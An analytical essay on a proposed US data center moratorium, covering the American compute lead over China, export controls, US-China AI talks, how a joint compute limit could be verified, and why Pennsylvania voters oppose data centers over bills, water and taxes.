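Letting companies finish sites under construction would help a great deal to preserve the lead, because the industry has many partly built sites and each month that American compute grows at its normal pace delays China's catching up by a month. The moratorium bill would stop work on those sites. A national law modeled on New York's would exempt projects with permits and would probably end before China caught up.

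American companies could also build data centers in other countries. If they replaced enough of the lost sites for their total compute to double each year, a seven-month lead would last more than four years. The companies would depend more on foreign governments, and American towns would avoid the noise but lose the tax revenue. However, the bill's export ban would prevent much of this overseas construction.

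The calculation probably understates how long the United States could keep its lead if it made AI leadership a priority. Under these assumptions, a three-month lead corresponds to only twice as much compute, and a seven-month lead to about five times as much, but the United States has seven times as much compute as China. Much of the American supply evidently goes to customers and competing projects, and does little to extend the lead. During a halt, companies could move some of that compute to research and training. Even if China tripled its compute every year, it would need almost two years to match the American stock.

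The calculation may also understate how quickly China could catch up, because a follower can copy methods that others have already proved. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that efficiency gains for developers who are catching up may be far faster than sixfold a year, perhaps 16-fold to 60-fold. A critic replied that this estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, that used an unusually large amount of compute for their results, so later developers could easily match them with less. Even if the high estimate is right, a follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so China would find it easier to catch up with the United States than to overtake it.

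A one-year national halt would therefore be a real risk to the lead in general ability and a smaller one to the lead in cybersecurity. The risk is much greater under the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill, whose halt has no end date. A three-year halt would erase either lead in most of the cases in the table.

### Export controls and Chinese chips

China's compute might not keep tripling. Export controls, which limit the sale or remote use of advanced AI chips abroad, are the main reason China has so few of these chips. But until recently, Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting chips in other countries.

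A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close that gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It does much of what McCormick's Remote Access Security Act would do, but a later administration could withdraw it without congressional approval.

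Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to foreign chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Under Raschka's method, a model that starts two months behind is eight months behind by the time its successor arrives if that takes six months, and 14 months behind if it takes a year. The gap between the two countries would grow less because other Chinese developers would release models in the meantime.

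Washington and American AI companies also acted that month against chip smuggling and distillation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that Chinese developers had relied on all three routes to stay close, and that losing them could extend the American lead from between three and six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper figure. In the calculation above, a nine-month lead would last about two years after American compute stopped growing, or about three years if the controls also cut China's compute growth from tripling to doubling.

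Controls would make a halt safer, but they would not reduce the amount of lead the United States gives up by halting. Suppose that China's compute doubles each year while American compute triples. The American lead then grows by almost two months a year without a halt and shrinks by almost three months a year with one. The difference is still about four and a half months, because a year of American growth adds that much to the lead. Supporters of a halt can fairly say that strict controls would give them time. Fetterman can reply that with both the controls and the new data centers, the country could have a longer lead than it has now.

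Some chips still reach China despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip owners explorer* cites an estimate that over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s did so in 2024, and reports suggest at least tens of thousands more chips in 2025. That is far short of the millions China would need to close the gap. Renting gave China access to more computing power, equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026, so the November rule is aimed at the right target. But it will be hard to enforce, because a customer can hide behind a company registered elsewhere or spread its work over several providers, each supplying too little computing power to count as "significant".

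American developers could also give away part of the lead. Senator McCormick said in the July speech published by his office that open-source and open-weight development must remain the default in the United States. A Chinese company can download an American open-weight model on the day it comes out, and no rule about chips will prevent that. Ergo is six months behind the best closed models, so such downloads currently reduce the lead only a little. They would reduce it much more if an American company released the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

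Chinese chips are improving as well. Huawei plans to put more computing power into each chip, connect many more chips into a single system and improve the software that runs them (Somala and Bye 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Somala and Bye expect large improvements by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia, because export controls limit the most important ways it could expand. Huawei's chips are slower and it makes fewer of them, so its total compute output is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei doubled that output every year for four years, it would still produce less than Nvidia does today.

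In the long run, controls may help Huawei by giving it a protected market. Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a license to import them. Each Huawei sale pays for more research and gives Chinese programmers a reason to write software for its chips instead of Nvidia's. Selling China more Nvidia chips might slow that process, but it would also give Chinese developers more compute now, when they are most short of it.

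The date of a halt therefore matters as well as its length. A pause in 2027 would come while China was still very short of chips. The moratorium bill is unlikely to become law before 2029, and by then Huawei could be several product generations further on, with plenty of electricity to run whatever chips it can make.

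## Could the United States and China slow down together?

These estimates all assume that China continues developing AI while the United States slows down. Sanders wants the two governments to agree to slow down together, which would answer Fetterman's main objection. They started talking about AI in 2026, but so far they have promised only to exchange views and warn each other about incidents, and neither has accepted a limit on AI development.

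### The Capitol Hill panel

On April 29, 2026, Sanders held a public discussion at the Capitol about the risk of losing control of AI. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal took part, and two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

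Both Chinese scholars advise their government. Xue, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is a member. Fox News noted before the event that China's science ministry backs the committee. Sanders also introduced Xue as a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution and Zeng as a member of a United Nations advisory board, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Neither man can commit Beijing to anything, but they are unlikely to say in public what their government strongly opposes, so the panel is some evidence that Beijing tolerates this kind of talk.

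Zeng came closest to proposing a limit. He said nobody had scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe, and he supported stopping its development for now. He also said people should never let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Xue wanted "safe zones", areas where the two countries could cooperate despite their rivalry. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, lists what these would include: joint work on safety technology, recognition of each other's standards, common technical protocols and shared monitoring of risks. These measures could make AI safer without slowing its development. Sanders wanted more, and compared the agreement needed to the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

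Before the panel began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. In an interview summarized by Fox, McCormick called the invitation "crazy" and cited China's record of espionage and intellectual property theft. Former Trump adviser Joe Grogan accused Sanders of waving "the flag of AI surrender" in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington*.

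The panel offered spies very little opportunity, since it was livestreamed and the Chinese speakers appeared on a screen. McCormick's worry applies better to the shared monitoring that Xue proposed, because an engineer who helps test a model learns what it can do and perhaps how to copy it. Grogan's charge poorly describes a treaty that would bind both countries, but he was also attacking the moratorium bill, which would halt American construction without waiting for China.

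In a post the next day, Sanders said he didn't understand how anyone could ignore leading scientists who warned that AI could escape human control, Axios reported. This explains why he wants to talk to China, but not why China would keep a promise. His nuclear comparison answers that question better. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals while each had missiles aimed at the other, so two countries can make an agreement without trusting each other, as long as they have some way to check that it's being kept.

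### What the governments wrote down, and what they only said

By September, Bessent was negotiating with China about AI himself. He met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue. Trump was much less enthusiastic in public. He told the United Nations that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the day of his summit with Xi Jinping he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department.

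The summit nevertheless produced two written commitments that both governments published. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments, and the White House used almost the same words but wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use that name. The Chinese text still calls it AI. If the two governments can't give the same account of what to call the technology, they will probably find it hard to define a dangerous model.

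They also didn't publish any rule about which incidents to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel could prevent a disaster if, for example, an American model accidentally broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing took it for an attack. It would work only if the country responsible noticed the incident and chose to report it.

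In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This resembles part of what Xue had proposed in April. The exchange was written into Bessent's prepared remarks, but only as an American expectation.

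Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. The Danish report *Trump* (B.T., 2026) says he called guardrails positive, at least at a minimal level. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions. The same day, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

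Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives China's written account. Xi said the countries should coordinate on AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's view, whereas it describes other items, such as an action plan for the wider relationship, as agreed by both sides. It does not mention guardrails or military AI.

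The claim about military AI comes from Bessent, who told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he put it more narrowly a moment later, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The narrower version would allow software to choose every target in an attack ordered by a general, which the broader version would rule out. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

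In 2024, under Xi and President Joe Biden, both governments put in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was only one sentence and nobody could verify it, but each side could at least quote it back to the other.

Fetterman is therefore right that no existing agreement would slow China down, but he would be wrong to assume that Beijing won't discuss one. In public, Xi has been more willing than Trump to talk about controlling AI, although he risks little by doing so while Trump refuses.

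### How to check a joint limit

Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that countries should begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They should then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alerts. Verification is much harder, and how hard depends on what they decide to limit.

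A joint halt to data center construction would be the easiest limit to check. Foundations, cooling equipment and power lines show up in satellite images, like those Cottier and Bye used to study Huawei's campus. But a halt would preserve the United States' sevenfold advantage in compute, and China would have little reason to accept that without something in return.

Both countries could instead accept the same ceiling on the size of a training run. That looks fairer, but inspectors would have to know how many chips each country has. Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later visit data centers to check that it is where its owner says it is. They would have more trouble finding chips that smugglers moved before the count began.

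Small errors in the count would matter. Suppose China has 10 million H100-equivalents in 2030, roughly its reported target, and inspectors miss 1% of them. Those 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, several times what Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

Those chips would need about 140 megawatts, so a single site would be large enough to attract attention. A cheating government could divide them among 14 sites of 10 megawatts each, which would look much like ordinary data centers. Training across several sites is slower and more complicated, but possible. National electricity statistics would not reveal the extra demand, because 140 megawatts is about 0.01% of what China generates.

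Power meters at known sites would be more useful. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use can rise and fall in a regular pattern. The power used to serve customers varies more with the time of day. An operator could hide the training pattern by running useless calculations during the pauses. Reinforcement learning is even harder to recognize, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

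To be confident about what the chips are doing, inspectors would have to examine the work itself. One method is to record the data going in and out of the chips, choose some short periods at random, and repeat the calculations on a computer both countries trust. If a fraction *q* of the recorded periods contains forbidden work and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. If 1% of the periods contain forbidden work, for example, checking 300 gives a 95% chance. Sampling can catch even a small amount of cheating, but only if the records are complete, and it can't find chips that were never on the list.

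*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, finds that countries could eventually check rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. These include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. If one method failed, others might still detect a violation. The report acknowledges that many of the necessary devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them. It covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips.

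That last gap would widen every year. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same result sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, about 800 chips would be enough after two years. They would draw just over a megawatt, and no satellite would pick out the building. A strict limit on compute would probably slow the search for better methods, so the number of chips needed might fall more slowly. But a fixed limit would still allow more capable models each year, and lowering it to prevent that would make it harder to enforce.

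*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues, is meant to address this. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, and restrict research into better methods. The logic is sound, since a treaty that limited only chips would gradually stop working. But inspectors would have to watch universities and small companies as well as the largest AI companies. And because a new idea uses no electricity until somebody tests it, restrictions on research would be extremely difficult to verify.

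Inspectors and their equipment create security risks. An inspector who can see what a chip is calculating may be able to steal the AI model running on it. China would also worry that the United States could use a monitoring feature in an American chip to spy on it or switch the chip off. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Engineers from both countries would probably have to design the monitoring devices together, which could take years.

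### Why either side might cheat, or keep its word

Suppose a government could gain an advantage worth *V* by secretly breaking the limit. Cheating would raise the chance of an AI disaster by *r*, and the government would lose *D* in such a disaster. It would also have a chance *q* of being caught, in which case it would lose *P*. Cheating makes sense if *V* is greater than *rD* + *qP*. Sanders's panel mainly tried to persuade people that *rD*, the expected loss from the added risk of disaster, is large. Better inspections would raise *q*.

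China has a reason to cheat because it is behind, and a secret program could let it catch up. Its government can also keep a project secret more easily than an American company can. The United States might cheat because its companies have spent heavily on data centers and its officials see the country's lead as a defense. Bessent told CNBC that American labs needed to stay ahead to protect against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Beijing also has reason to doubt that an American promise would last, because Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and from a missile treaty with Russia a year later, after accusing Moscow of violating it.

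Even so, both countries could prefer a limit to an open race. Neither government would benefit from an AI system that nobody controls, and both would suffer if criminals got a model that could attack banks or design a virus. A joint limit would also preserve a lead that the United States might otherwise lose as Chinese chips improve, while restraining a competitor that has far more compute than China. Sam Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which suggests that at least one large American company could accept a limit.

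China would probably ask for something in return. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Washington could offer to sell China more chips if China accepted monitoring of both the new chips and those it already has. But the sales would reduce the American advantage in compute before anyone had tested the monitoring, and a president would find the deal hard to defend if the inspections failed.

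An agreement could also be worthwhile even if some violations went undetected, as long as inspectors found any large one before the cheating country had gained much from it. If they took three months to find a secret training program, the other country would have lost perhaps three months before it could resume its own work. The United States could recover from that more easily than China because it has many more chips. But if the secret program produced a system that could rapidly improve itself, three months might be far too long. That possibility strengthens the case for agreeing on limits early, while a cheating country would still progress slowly enough to be caught in time.

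## Who opposes data centers, and why

Since August, Fetterman has blamed China for opposition to data centers in the United States. He is mostly wrong. Chinese state media and fake accounts have attacked American data centers, but nobody has shown that they changed many minds. Their main complaint, that data centers raise household electricity bills, is largely true in Pennsylvania.

### What the polls found

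The Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026) covers a survey of 760 likely Pennsylvania voters that the newspaper ran with The New York Times and Siena University from August 17 to 21. Pollsters asked about building data centers for AI in the United States. According to The Center Square, 62% strongly or somewhat opposed it and 33% supported it. Opposition reached 83% among voters under 30. Just over half of Republicans supported construction, while 77% of Democrats opposed it.

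Republicans answer differently when the question is about a data center in their own community. From July 9 to 13, Quinnipiac University asked 895 registered Pennsylvania voters, "Would you support or oppose building an AI data center in your community?" (*44% of Voters Say They Are Financially Worse Off*, 2026). Overall, 74% were opposed and 16% were in favor. Among Republicans, 64% were opposed, compared with 82% of Democrats. In an August Franklin & Marshall College survey of 501 registered voters, 79% opposed a data center in their community (Yost, *Franklin & Marshall College Poll Release*, 2026).

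These surveys have different samples, so the gap between them is only approximate. Still, many Pennsylvania Republicans apparently want the country to build data centers, but somewhere else. Fetterman's argument about China is unlikely to persuade them, because they can agree that America must win the AI race and still oppose a data center near their homes.

Opposition has grown quickly. A survey for the news site Heatmap found registered voters evenly split in August 2025 on having a data center nearby. By May 2026, 71% were opposed, according to Masley's *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026). POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) found less opposition in October, when half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January. After the midterms, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* still found a majority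 opposed.

Opposition to data centers near people's homes had risen across the political spectrum since January, according to Parks (2026) in *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum*. Democrats have moved further than others toward opposition. A July survey found views becoming more polarized, according to Long and Blaeser (2026) in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*.

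The best national evidence on reasons comes from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 10,548 adults from July 20 to August 9. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, gives the share who consider data centers "mostly bad" for each of these:

| Effect on | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
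| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

Pew asked people what data centers do rather than why they oppose them, but the order matches what opponents tell reporters. Kelly Harrison, a 29-year-old from Conshohocken who goes to township meetings to fight a project there, told The Inquirer that she worries about her home's value, noise and air pollution, and then about the wider environment.

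Some of the opposition may be about AI itself, because zoning hearings give people who fear for their jobs a way to object that they don't have at the ballot box. Yost reports that 76% of Pennsylvania voters were nervous about recent developments in AI and only 19% were excited, while 84% wanted the federal government to regulate AI companies more closely.

Dislike of AI can't explain all of the opposition, however. In the Quinnipiac survey, 47% of Pennsylvania voters had an unfavorable opinion of AI, while 74% opposed a data center in their community. So at least 27% of voters opposed a local data center without having an unfavorable opinion of AI, and "anti-AI" is a poor description of them.

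Tim Malloy, a Quinnipiac polling analyst, told The Inquirer (2026) that people opposed data centers because of noise, water and taxes, and added that they did not understand exactly what data centers were. His survey gives little support to the idea that ignorance drives the opposition. Among voters who followed news about data centers very closely, 86% were opposed, compared with 60% of those who paid little attention. People who are already angry about data centers may read more about them, but the news has evidently not reassured them.

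### Republicans change course

In November 2025, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, celebrated a $40 billion Google investment and called his state "the epicenter of AI development". By August 2026 his Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa, was attacking him for courting data centers. *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026) reports that Abbott then promised to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers and to hold up projects while officials reviewed their energy use. Trump called the shift a mistake, and Abbott's office replied that "Texans must come first".

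Abbott was running for reelection, so his new position is better evidence of what he thought Texans wanted than of his own views. Republican strategists in Ohio had reached a similar conclusion about voters there. In an August memo, the party's Senate campaign committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around" the neck of Senator Jon Husted, whose Democratic opponent was running ads about them. The committee suggested that voters might prefer a Republican who would allow a data center only if the community approved it in a vote and the developer paid for its own power and water. Requiring a vote would give towns considerably more control than McCormick's covenant would.

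Local Republican officials face the same pressure. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, represents Breckinridge and Daviess counties, which have both passed one-year moratoriums. E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* reports that a third county in his district, Meade, voted down a data center after 3,000 people signed a petition. The same month, Guthrie asked the White House and the FBI to find out whether China was behind some of the opposition.

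### The case for Chinese influence

Guthrie sent his letter on June 4 with two other Republicans, Bob Latta of Ohio and John Joyce of Pennsylvania. They cited evidence that "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" against American AI, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. They relied on reports by two advocacy groups, the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power The Future, which promotes fossil fuels. Portuondo (2026) notes in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* that the reports show funding relationships and similar messages but do not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and particular campaigns. Trump was asked on June 4 whether he worried about Chinese funding and said he did not.

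The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), the more detailed of the two reports, begins with Chinese state media. In October 2025 the broadcaster CGTN blamed data centers for a spike in American energy prices, and China Daily and Global Times ran similar pieces the following spring. All three outlets published the pieces under their own names. The Institute does not show how many Americans saw them or that they changed anyone's mind.

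The Institute also traces money from Neville Roy Singham, an American former technology executive who lives in Shanghai. He put about $278 million into six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. A 2023 New York Times investigation found that his network produced material closely aligned with Chinese government positions. This is the strongest part of the case about money, because the link to Beijing's views is well documented. But many of the articles the Institute cites attack American chip export controls, not data centers. The clearest exception is CodePink, an antiwar group that got about a quarter of its budget from Singham's network and criticized two Meta data centers by name in January 2026.

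Most of the other foreign money in the report is European. The Institute describes over $2 billion that foundations tied to foreign donors gave to American advocacy groups of many kinds. The donors include the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation, founded by a British billionaire. The Institute cites an estimate that 12 groups fighting data centers received $39 million in foreign money, mainly from Swiss, British and Danish donors. In its clearest example, Wyss's foundation gave $1.26 million in 2024 to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform, one of the more than 230 groups that signed the December 2025 letter asking for a national moratorium. Such grants are not evidence of Chinese involvement, though voters may reasonably want to know about them.

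The Institute makes its boldest claim about effects on a companion site, *Anatomy of a Psy-op* (Lyman, 2026). Lyman counts 21 campaigns in 14 states by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small far-left party, and says they stalled about $23.6 billion of investment. The Inquirer puts American data center projects under way or planned at $2.3 trillion, so even if the party caused all those delays, it would have held up about 1% of the total. Masley, who thinks Chinese influence has been negligible, says groups that overlap with the party have blocked projects in one or two places, with the help of many angry residents.

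Other Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate, but they drew on the same research. A June letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office cites the Institute's report in a footnote, and a July letter from the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) also relies on it. The Gooden letter also cites Fox News reports of a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding. A grand jury can obtain bank records that a think tank can't, so it may eventually produce better evidence, but the existence of an investigation isn't proof.

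On August 27, McCormick shared reports mentioning a Republican investigation, apparently the one led by Jason Smith of Missouri, chair of the House Ways and Means Committee. Smith said he had "tracked down Chinese money" in groups organizing protests, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*.

In July Smith's House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed three nonprofits connected to Singham: BreakThrough News, Tricontinental and The People's Forum. The committee's announcement, *ICYMI* (2026), does not mention data centers. The subpoenas ask for records of foreign funding and any contact with foreign governments, which suggests that the committee did not yet have the documents it needed. McCormick's wording, that Chinese money "may be funding" such groups, is therefore fairer than Smith's. In September Smith and John Moolenaar, who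 chairs the House committee on China, took their allegations to the tax authorities, according to *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026).

The three nonprofits did not immediately respond to NOTUS. In 2021, The People's Forum defended Singham's support by calling him "a Marxist comrade" who gave most of his wealth to groups working on education and culture. Food & Water Watch, which has led the push for a national moratorium, dismissed the June letter as "disingenuous attacks". Its policy director, Jim Walsh, said people opposed data centers because of energy bills, water use, pollution and disruption to communities. In Pennsylvania, the activist Karen Feridun responded to police monitoring of opponents by saying that attempts to silence them would make them louder, according to The Inquirer's *You hate data centers. They think you could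 be a terrorist*.

### Amplifying a complaint and causing it

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is the best evidence from inside a technology platform. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to staff at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The operators wrote their instructions in Chinese and posed as Americans online. They asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips about rising electricity prices. Fake accounts posted these on X with links to real news stories.

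This covert influence campaign was real, and it supports Fetterman's claim that somebody in China is trying to stir up opposition. But OpenAI found no evidence that it spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts, and the posts appeared to get little genuine engagement. OpenAI needs data centers and would benefit if people distrusted those who oppose them, so its finding that the campaign had little reach is especially believable.

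"Misinformation" also fits these posts poorly. The operators lied about who they were, but they based one comic strip on a real local newspaper report about electricity prices. A separate network spread a falsehood about a breach of ChatGPT users' data, but that had nothing to do with data centers.

To show that China caused the opposition, Fetterman would need evidence that many people would hold a different view without the Chinese material. The size of the shift alone makes that unlikely. The Heatmap surveys imply that opposition among registered voters rose by at least 21 percentage points in nine months, which is more than 36 million of roughly 174 million voters. To account for even a tenth of that change, Chinese propaganda would have had to persuade over 3.6 million Americans. The posts drew too little genuine engagement to have done that. State media and Singham's nonprofits have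 larger audiences, but nobody has shown that they had an effect close to that size.

The timing also fits a domestic cause better. Many Pennsylvania households began paying more for electricity in June 2025, four months before the CGTN video. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the fake accounts were active the following winter. By late 2025, Emerson College Polling found that 71% of Pennsylvanians were concerned about data centers' electricity use and 70% about their water use. Domino Theory reports that Samm Sacks, who studies technology in the United States and China, thinks Chinese outlets are probably exploiting complaints Americans already had.

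The theory that China pays for the opposition had spread among technology investors before Fetterman took it up. Brumfiel describes the fund manager Gavin Baker raising it on *All-In*, the podcast that hosted Fetterman and McCormick in June. On the other side of the debate, Domino Theory cites reporting that Build American AI, a nonprofit with links to executives at OpenAI and Palantir, pays influencers to promote AI and "stoke fears about China". By the standard Fetterman applies to data center opponents, this funding would make his own position suspect too.

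Some supporters of data centers consider the accusation a tactical mistake. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, wants the data centers built, but he wrote that pretending anxiety about AI is fake was "the surest path to failure". If Fetterman's allies believe Beijing invented the complaints, they have little reason to fix the problems people are complaining about.

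### Electricity bills in Pennsylvania

PJM Interconnection runs the power grid and wholesale electricity market for all or part of 13 states, including Pennsylvania and Virginia, and for Washington, D.C. Its customers pay for the electricity they use and for power plants' promise to be available when demand is highest. PJM sets the price of that promise, called capacity, at auction. If forecast demand grows faster than the supply of plants, the price can rise steeply.

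Capacity cost $29 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024, $270 for the following year and $329 for the year after that. A December 2025 auction set the price for the year beginning in June 2027 at $333. The last two prices were the highest that PJM's rules allowed. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion of the cost of the last three auctions, or nearly half, to data centers, including some not yet built.

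A household that draws two kilowatts when the grid is busiest pays under $2 a month for capacity at the $29 price and about $20 at $333. If data centers are responsible for nearly half of that, they add around $10 a month. Actual bills vary because utilities buy some power in advance. PPL, the utility that serves Allentown and Scranton, raised its standard supply price by 16% in June 2025, which added about $15 a month to an average home's bill. An increase of that size is enough to anger people in a state where 57% of voters told Franklin & Marshall that they had difficulty paying their utility bills.

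Data centers were one of several causes. Old power plants had closed, new ones had waited years for a connection to the grid, and PJM had lowered its estimate of how reliably gas plants run in extreme cold. Growing demand also doesn't always raise bills. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that over the previous five years, prices had generally risen less in states where demand grew faster, because more customers were sharing the cost of the wires. That works best where there is spare power, but in PJM's December 2025 auction, supply fell 6.6 gigawatts short of the reserve target.

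Fetterman is right that Pennsylvania is rich in energy. It sends more electricity to other states than any other state does. But Pennsylvanians buy capacity in the same regional market as Virginians, so they help pay for the growth in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. A moratorium in Pennsylvania alone would give its households only limited relief. A national halt would do more. Requiring each new data center to bring its own power supply would also do more, and would allow construction to continue.

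### Water and the "one tenth of 1%"

Fetterman's "maybe one tenth of 1%" in the Grabien clip most likely referred to data centers' share of the country's total water use. It doesn't match their share of electricity use, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated at 4.4% in 2023, 44 times his figure.

Fetterman's figure for water, a tenth of 1%, is about right. The laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed roughly 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, or about 48 million gallons a day. That is about 0.015% of the 322 billion gallons a day that Americans took from rivers, lakes and wells in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey. The power plants that supplied the data centers consumed another 211 billion gallons in 2023. Including that water raises the share to about 0.2%, so his figure lies between the two estimates.

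These figures cover all data centers, not just those for AI, and companies have built many more since 2023. But even if on-site use had tripled, it would still be less than 0.05% of the national total. The comparison with almonds is also accurate, since California's almond orchards use over a trillion gallons a year, more than 50 times what data centers used on site.

Data centers can use a far higher share of a single town's water. In 2021 Google's data centers in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, used more than a quarter of the city's water. Pennsylvania is much wetter than California, so most sites there probably won't cause a shortage, but a town with a few wells should find out how much water a project would use on a hot day during a drought. Many newer data centers recirculate their cooling liquid and evaporate very little. Some of those designs need more electricity for cooling,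 so easing a town's worries about water can increase the load on the grid.

### Taxes and permanent jobs

Trump promised in August that places with data centers would have "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place". Most of the jobs end when construction does. Virginia's legislative research agency found in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 people once it is running, but up to 1,500 at the peak of construction. Amazon promised at least 1,250 permanent jobs with its $20 billion investment in Pennsylvania, or $16 million per job. Electricians and pipefitters can earn very good money during a long building boom, and they would bear much of the immediate loss from a national halt to construction.

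The tax revenue can be large. The same Virginia agency found that data centers supplied 31% of local revenue in Loudoun County, outside Washington. Much of this comes from the county's tax on the computers inside the buildings, which are worth far more than the buildings and which companies replace every few years. Statewide, some of the gain is offset by Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers, which cost $928 million in fiscal year 2023.

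Pennsylvania towns are unlikely to get the same windfall. Local governments there tax land and buildings but not business equipment, so the servers, the most valuable part of a data center, add nothing to their property tax revenue. School districts and townships can still collect a good deal from a large building unless they have agreed to waive the tax for several years. The legislature could let them tax the servers too, but developers would then have less reason to choose Pennsylvania over Ohio.
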